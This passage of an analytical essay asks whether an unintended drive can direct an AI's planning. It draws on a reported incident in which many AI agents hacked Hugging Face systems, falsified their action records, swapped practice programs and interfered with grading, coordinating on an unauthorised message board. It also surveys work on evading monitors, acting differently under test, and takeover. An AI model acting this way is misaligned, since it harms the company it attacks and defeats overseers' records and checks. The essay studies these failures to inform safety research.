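The agents worked on swapping the practice programs for easier ones, falsifying the records of their actions and interfering with the grading. When one approach stalled, they moved effort to another.

The agents understood Hugging Face's systems well enough to get a long way into them, but they wrongly believed that the scorer read the records, and their whole operation aimed to defeat that check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so any agent could have passed just by handing in the proof.

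Poor feedback seems to explain this mistake better than wishful thinking does, as it did for the misinformed gambler, because the mistake made the agents' task much harder. An agent that tried to enter a system soon learned whether the attempt had worked, but its run ended when it submitted an answer, so it never saw how the answer was scored.

Concealment was common but mostly aimed at the scorer. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% of the records contained small, successful tests of how to tamper with them. The investigators found plenty of reasoning about getting past automated security checks, but reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak. The agents also showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read about the cheating there.

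The evidence of conflicting aims is mixed. Many agents wrote that the attack went beyond what they had permission to do. One refused to join, and another kept its stolen access but would not delete or restart the company's machines. When an agent proposed asking a researcher by email for access to private data, a second agent objected that this would manipulate an outsider, and the first dropped the idea.

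Such scruples rarely changed the agents' behaviour much. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but carried on, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". This agent made an excuse but admitted the facts, whereas the trained Llama models argued that they were keeping to their principles. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered reporting the activity to people outside the group, but none did.

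### Learned routines and playing a part

Some of this may have been closer to habit than to planning. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI told CyberScoop that this model was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", and that the training also aimed to improve collaboration between agents. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If training rewarded the results, an impossible task or a message from another agent might set off a learned response. One lesson OpenAI lists from the incident is that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

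The way agents joined the attack fits this explanation. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part. Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and some took whatever job was available without much deliberation. Most agents in the test never used the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and even if the total was only 20,000, the 1,200 on the board made up just 6%. We don't know how many of the others found the board and stayed away.

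But some agents stopped when an action no longer served their purpose, which is evidence against the explanation that they acted out of habit. One agent, which had organised much of the research, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the practice programs. It seemed to lose interest in the attack after others reported no connection. Another prepared to interfere with the scorer, then estimated that this would help it less than 5% of the time and might make it lose its score more than 20% of the time. It removed its preparations minutes before submitting.

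These few examples come from about 1,300 very long records, so they show that some agents were responding to consequences, not that most were. OpenAI could test this by repeating the exercise in a sealed environment and telling half the agents partway through that the scorer ignores their records. Agents pursuing a passing score should then hand in the proof and stop, while agents following a routine should continue.

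Knowing how the behaviour arose would also help. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. This was outside the scope of the inquiry at OpenAI.

Role-play could also explain part of it. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about hackers and loyal comrades. The agents called themselves a collective and talked about teams, owners and deadlines. One told another to go ahead with a risky experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", a term from computer games. An agent that wanted only its own score would not give up its chance of passing to help the rest, but one playing a loyal group member might well do so.

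Role-play explains why the agents chose their aim better than it explains why they succeeded, because the servers were real and the agents had to find out what worked on them. If a role can direct that much planning, it does what a desire would do, and the practical difference is what would stop it. An agent playing a role should lose interest when the other players' messages disappear, while one that wants to pass should carry on alone. Some agents had tried to cheat before they knew the others existed, so the role can't explain how the cheating started.

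### An aim that was most of the job

OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they were working under reduced safeguards. The agents were already using their hacking skills to try to pass, so they only had to turn those skills on a target nobody had authorised. Running a large group was not part of the task, but the main model's training had prepared it for collaboration. A model that broke into a company while doing someone's accounts would be stronger evidence that models can use unrelated abilities to pursue a stray aim.

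The aim was hardly unrelated to the agents' task either. They were there to get a passing score and had little else to do. The debaters were in the same position, but they kept to the rules. A student who breaks into an examiner's office wants to pass, as his teachers want him to, but cares too little about how he does it. The solicitor's case is different because his job gave him no reason to pursue the aim that led him to steal.

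This limits what the incident can show about a mostly cooperative model with one misaligned drive. For example, an agent that values passing at 10 and staying within its permissions at 3 would break the rules whenever that was the only way to pass. But if a model valued its users' interests at 10 and some stray aim at 3, it would not pursue the stray aim when doing so would harm them, however well it could plan. The agents at Hugging Face resemble the first case, so they show what a dominant aim can do, but not how much a weak one could.

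Researchers could study the second case directly by training an otherwise helpful model to prefer reports longer than ten pages, then giving it work in which another program cuts every report to five. If the preference only biases its judgement, the model might argue that the shorter reports leave out something important. If the preference can also direct the model's general abilities, the model might look for a way round the limit or invent a reason for a colleague to lift it. The researchers could then train the preference away and see whether those efforts stop.

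## How far the human evidence can guide expectations about AI

Some human desires direct a person's planning against their other aims. A mostly cooperative AI model may also be good at planning and have one drive that conflicts with the rest of what it does. If so, that drive might direct the model's planning too.

The human cases show that people can plan well for something they wish they didn't want, as many people addicted to heroin do. This evidence comes from only one kind of mind, but it counts against the idea that a good planner must first have resolved the conflicts among its desires.

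They don't give a probability for trained models. All people share roughly the same mental design, so studying more people adds little information about other designs. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a strong desire can direct planning in any mind that plans at all. Otherwise it depends on the design, and she gives the human design a 50% chance of allowing it. After learning of one clear human case, she should raise the 20% to

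0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.

A million more human cases should leave it at 33%, because both hypotheses now predict them equally well.

Nobody knows the human rate either, because surveys of Parkinson's patients counted compulsions and not the planning behind them.

### Models that learn from human writing

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to think the human evidence is relevant to AI. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that further training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. The paper recommends reasoning about the assistant's psychology much as we would about a person's.

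However, such a character would resemble people as they appear in writing. Embezzlers with clever plans are far more common in novels and newspapers than in ordinary life, and few novels or newspapers describe a gambler who gives up when he finds his usual site blocked. A model could learn the embezzler's plan without anything like his craving, so how often people make such plans would be a poor guide to how often models do. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether a model has sources of agency outside the assistant character, and their account gives no reason to expect such sources to resemble a person.

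### Drives and planners with different histories

Human drives evolved alongside human planning. Alexander's *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how evolution began with fixed responses, such as growing towards light, and later produced drives such as hunger, which an animal can satisfy in whatever way suits its situation. A hungry man doesn't need an instinct for opening fridges, because he can work out how to open one.

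The human cases probably overstate the risk that an unintended drive would direct a model's planning. Hunger would be much less useful to people if it couldn't direct their planning, whereas a model's unintended drive may be an accident of training, unconnected to its planning. But people also plan how to get heroin, which played no part in human evolution. A new desire can evidently direct planning if it works through the same reward system as the old ones, and developers also use rewards to train models.

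Alexander tentatively pictures the self as a planning module that competes with older instincts, with the outcome depending partly on which has earned more reward in the past. An AI might develop similarly. Training would first produce quick tricks for doing a task, and later a planner on top of them. At first the planner would do worse than the tricks, so the system would rely mostly on them. Further training should shift control to the planner, but in some situations the tricks might still control the AI's behavior, and it would then show weakness of will.

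A drive that competes with the planner causes lapses, as when a smoker lights up without thinking, but it doesn't produce a cover story. The Claude models that skipped the hard parts of long jobs, then admitted it when asked, behaved a little like this. If stray drives in AI are mostly of this kind, they are less dangerous than the solicitor's was.

Alexander's account doesn't settle whether a stray drive in an AI would compete with planning, as a reflex might, or work through it, as hunger does when it sends someone to the fridge. He also expects weakness of will to be a passing stage, probably followed by single-minded AIs.

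In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out another difference between human evolution and AI training. Natural selection couldn't make people want to spread their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept of genes. It gave them substitutes, such as a desire for sex, which they can now satisfy while using contraception. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are from human text before developers train it to behave well, so developers can aim at those concepts more directly. That makes an unintended drive somewhat less likely, although a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it.

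### Whether planning spreads from one aim to another

People may have less of a general planner than the argument assumes. A teenager comparing universities may just be doing what everyone around him does at that age. Someone who orders a cake a week ahead may have learned from other people that this is how to get one. If human planning is a collection of such habits, spread by imitation and social approval, there is no general planner for a desire to take over. A desire could trigger only the habits that a person has learned to connect with it.

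Some of the human evidence fits this. Drug users can learn from one another how to raise money and find a seller, and coming into money is a familiar excuse for sudden spending. But a ready-made habit would not have kept the solicitor's cover story going for two years. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, write that people can form complex, many-step plans, often by simulating the result of each action. Cognitive scientists mostly model this as a search through a tree of possible actions. People could learn from others when to plan and what to plan for, and still use a general ability to do the planning.

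*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between Jeremy Gillen and someone called Matt, discusses the same question for AI models. They ask whether an AI that could complete a six-month research project would also hack into a server to get more processors.

Matt thinks a system might know about many things without considering all of them when it plans. It might choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. A model trained for research might likewise understand how to break into a server, yet never consider doing it.

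Gillen replies that research constantly requires noticing that something is missing, working out where to find it and getting it. A model that has learned to do this in thousands of different situations should also do it when it is short of processors. He claims that any truly original project would include over ten steps that are further from the model's training than the break-in is.

Matt objects that models often can't use what they know. For example, a language model may name Tom Cruise's mother correctly but fail to name her son when given her name. Gillen accepts that particular facts may be hard to reach, but thinks the routine of looking for what is needed would still be general.

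Gillen's argument is convincing for aims that arise from the work itself, such as getting processors to help with research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved as he would predict. The argument is weaker for a drive unrelated to the work, which the model has had no practice in pursuing. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* questions the broader assumption that AI will plan for consequences. It argues that two common stories about how AI might seize power both depend on such planning, and finds several arguments for expecting it unconvincing.

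### One life or a thousand copies

A person has one body and a continuous life, so a desire can return every day until a plan is finished. Many models work on a task for minutes or hours and retain no memory of it afterwards, so a stray drive has less time to influence a plan than it did in the solicitor's case. But a model can take ten steps in an afternoon, without the overnight break in which a person's resolve may recover.

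Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. If 1,000 copies each attempted a ten-step plan, with a 60% chance of continuing at each step, about six would finish it. A drive too weak to carry one person through a long plan could therefore still carry a few copies through it. But nearly 600 other copies would start the plan and abandon it, giving overseers many more chances to notice than one person acting secretly would.

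### Shame, and whether an AI would feel it

People who scheme usually have to get past shame and the fear of punishment. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes much of this restraint to one part of the brain's reward system, which he calls Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when someone paying attention to them seems pleased, and bad when that person seems upset. It also responds to imagined reactions, so people can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

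Byrnes thinks Approval Reward also supports most long-term plans. Someone saving for a car feels proud each time he puts money aside, and may tell his friends about his progress, so he enjoys the plan from the start. A plan that nobody would admire lacks this support. The money games fit his account, because people avoided learning whom they hurt even when the experimenters couldn't tell who had made which choice.

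If AI systems lack such a drive, the human cases understate the risk, because most human schemes have to overcome imagined disapproval. Byrnes says that language models show some of the same restraint because they imitate people. Asked whether it will last as they become more powerful, he answers "Beats me". He expects systems that learn mainly from rewards to have no Approval Reward unless programmers build it in, which nobody knows how to do. He thinks that secretly rewarding a robot whenever it seems to follow the rules would teach it to want people to notice it following them.

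*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 dialogue by Byrnes, extends the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He holds that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, who are mostly not ruthless. To go far beyond what people know, an AI would have to choose actions for their results, and he thinks this makes it ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. A reader objected that developers already increasingly train language models on rewards. Such models might go beyond imitation and still keep the human-like aims they started with.

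Approval Reward would also affect what it means to "disown" a drive. Byrnes thinks the desires people endorse are mostly those that would impress their friends and the people they admire. An AI without this reward might have conflicting aims but not want to be rid of any of them. Byrnes tentatively expects such an AI to divide its efforts between them.

The weaker aim could then get more than we would expect from a single choice. Suppose a model that values its users' interests at 10 and a stray aim at 3 can divide its time between them, and each extra hour spent on an aim is worth less than the last. If *x* is the share of its time spent on the stray aim, and the total value is

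10 log(1 − *x*) + 3 log *x*,

the best choice of *x* is 3/13, or about 23%. Nobody knows whether a model's aims would combine in this way, but if they did, even a weak drive would get a steady share of the model's planning.

Byrnes's account of the brain is still a hypothesis, and whether a wish for approval restrains people depends on whose approval they want. One reader of his post reported that he began to feel proud of selfish acts after he replaced the person whose judgement he imagined with a fictional character he had chosen. At Hugging Face, one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to carry on. An AI with something like Approval Reward could also behave badly if the audience it imagined approved of bad behaviour.

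### Rewards for success and greater ability

Developers often train models directly on whether they complete a task. Few people have such intensive practice at getting one kind of result. This is a reason to expect models to pursue aims close to the task, such as passing a test, more persistently than people do and with less care about how they succeed. Byrnes thinks that training a system on outcomes tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

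Training should usually weaken a drive that is unrelated to the model's task, because a model that spends time on a private aim does its task worse and earns less reward. But such a drive may happen to raise the score during training and do harm only later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one it can never fully satisfy, and so will always want more resources. This is plausible if the AI has enough preferences. If it had 20, each with an independent 10% chance of being impossible to fully satisfy, the chance of at least one such preference would be 88%. But Carlsmith replies that the AI's other motives may outweigh such a preference unless taking over has almost no downside.

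Greater ability could let an AI act on its rationalizations with little risk, because it would have more ways to succeed. The human cases don't cover that situation, since none of the people in them had much chance of getting away with everything. A solicitor who could have altered his accountants' records without risk might have kept stealing for decades. But more capable models may also be better at spotting a bad excuse, as Gemini was when it checked the Llama models' reasoning, so ability could strengthen restraint as well as planning.

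### Whether safe motives need to be human-like

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to give AIs a tangle of drives unlike any person's. Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic when he published his essay, thinks this is plausible but doesn't accept that it dooms attempts to make AI safe.

He asks what developers need the motives to do. If they wanted an AI to pursue the best possible future with unlimited power, a small error in its aims could be disastrous. They need much less from its motives if they want an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. In that case, the motives that matter most rule out certain actions, as an honest person refuses to lie without trying to minimise the total number of lies in the world.

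In Carlsmith's example, one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The second AI may still behave honestly in the new situations it meets. Similarly, two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases and still both tell the truth at work. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would, but they can recognise cats reliably enough in photographs unlike those they were trained on.

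The comparison with a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog leaves out the benefit that a misjudgement can bring to whoever makes it. The solicitor gained by deciding that he was only borrowing, and the trained Llama models tended to find that their principles permitted whatever they had learned to recommend. A rule against stealing stops someone only if he recognises what he is doing as stealing. Belief distortion could therefore be dangerous even if it affects only the model's judgement of what is allowed, because it could remove the restraint that kept a stray drive from directing its planning.

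Carlsmith recognises that an AI may find a route to power that its scruples don't rule out, even if those scruples are perfectly human-like. He also thinks developers will have to give restraints limited weight, since an AI absolutely forbidden to lie might become obsessed with avoiding the smallest chance of a false statement. So making motives more human-like would help developers predict what a model will do, but it would not solve the problem.

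### Inspecting and retraining a model

Developers can run a model thousands of times in slightly different situations, look for signs of a drive inside it and retrain it, whereas no psychologist could make the solicitor relive the same two years without pramipexole. This difference is probably the strongest reason to expect less trouble from models than from people.

Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase a model's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly before giving it important work. They could then check a small random sample of that work, so that the model couldn't tell which jobs they were checking. He also recommends keeping some tests out of training, because a model trained on every test may learn to pass them without losing the underlying drive.

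These methods should work well on a drive that causes slanted judgements or occasional lapses. A drive that can direct planning is harder to find, because the model may behave well whenever it suspects a test. Carlsmith says he is very worried about this. Developers therefore have the least advantage in the case that matters most. But if they found even one copy that behaves differently when it thinks nobody is checking, they could study the drive in detail.

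### Observations that would replace the analogy

Researchers can test directly whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give models the same task repeatedly and separate consistent errors from random ones. If the right answer is 100, a model that always says 110 makes only consistent errors. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half is also off by 10 each time, but its errors are entirely random. Hägele and colleagues call the random share of a model's error its incoherence.

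Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less incoherent in others, so scale alone seems unlikely to remove incoherence. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. That fits Alexander's prediction of weak-willed AIs.

But the measure can't separate belief distortion from commandeering, since either could produce the same error every time. It could also miss a drive that rarely prevails. If six copies in 1,000 carried out a skilful plan and the rest did their jobs, the failures would look mostly random, even though those six would be the ones to worry about.

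An experiment on how planning spreads would address the question more directly. Researchers could give a model a harmless stray preference and confirm that at first it only slants the model's judgement. They would then train the model to plan long projects unrelated to the preference, and put an obstacle in the way of satisfying it. If the model used its planning skill to get round the obstacle, planning learned for one purpose would have become available for another. A second copy with the same planning training but no stray preference would show whether the model would have gone round the obstacle anyway.

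Matt also proposes looking inside the model. Researchers would teach it a complex procedure, then train it to behave oddly in one narrow situation, and examine whether the odd behaviour uses the procedure or bypasses it. He expects a bypass in simple cases, and Gillen came to agree for cases where the odd behaviour is only a single word. A stray drive that bypasses the planner would resemble a habit, however strange the behaviour it produced.

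Repeating such experiments could provide a probability estimate, which human cases can't. If none of 60 separately trained models planned for its stray preference, the true rate among models of that kind would probably be below 5%, because a 5% rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no cases in 60. The models would need to differ in design and training, since 60 copies of one model would count as little more than one observation. They would also have to be unable to recognise the test.
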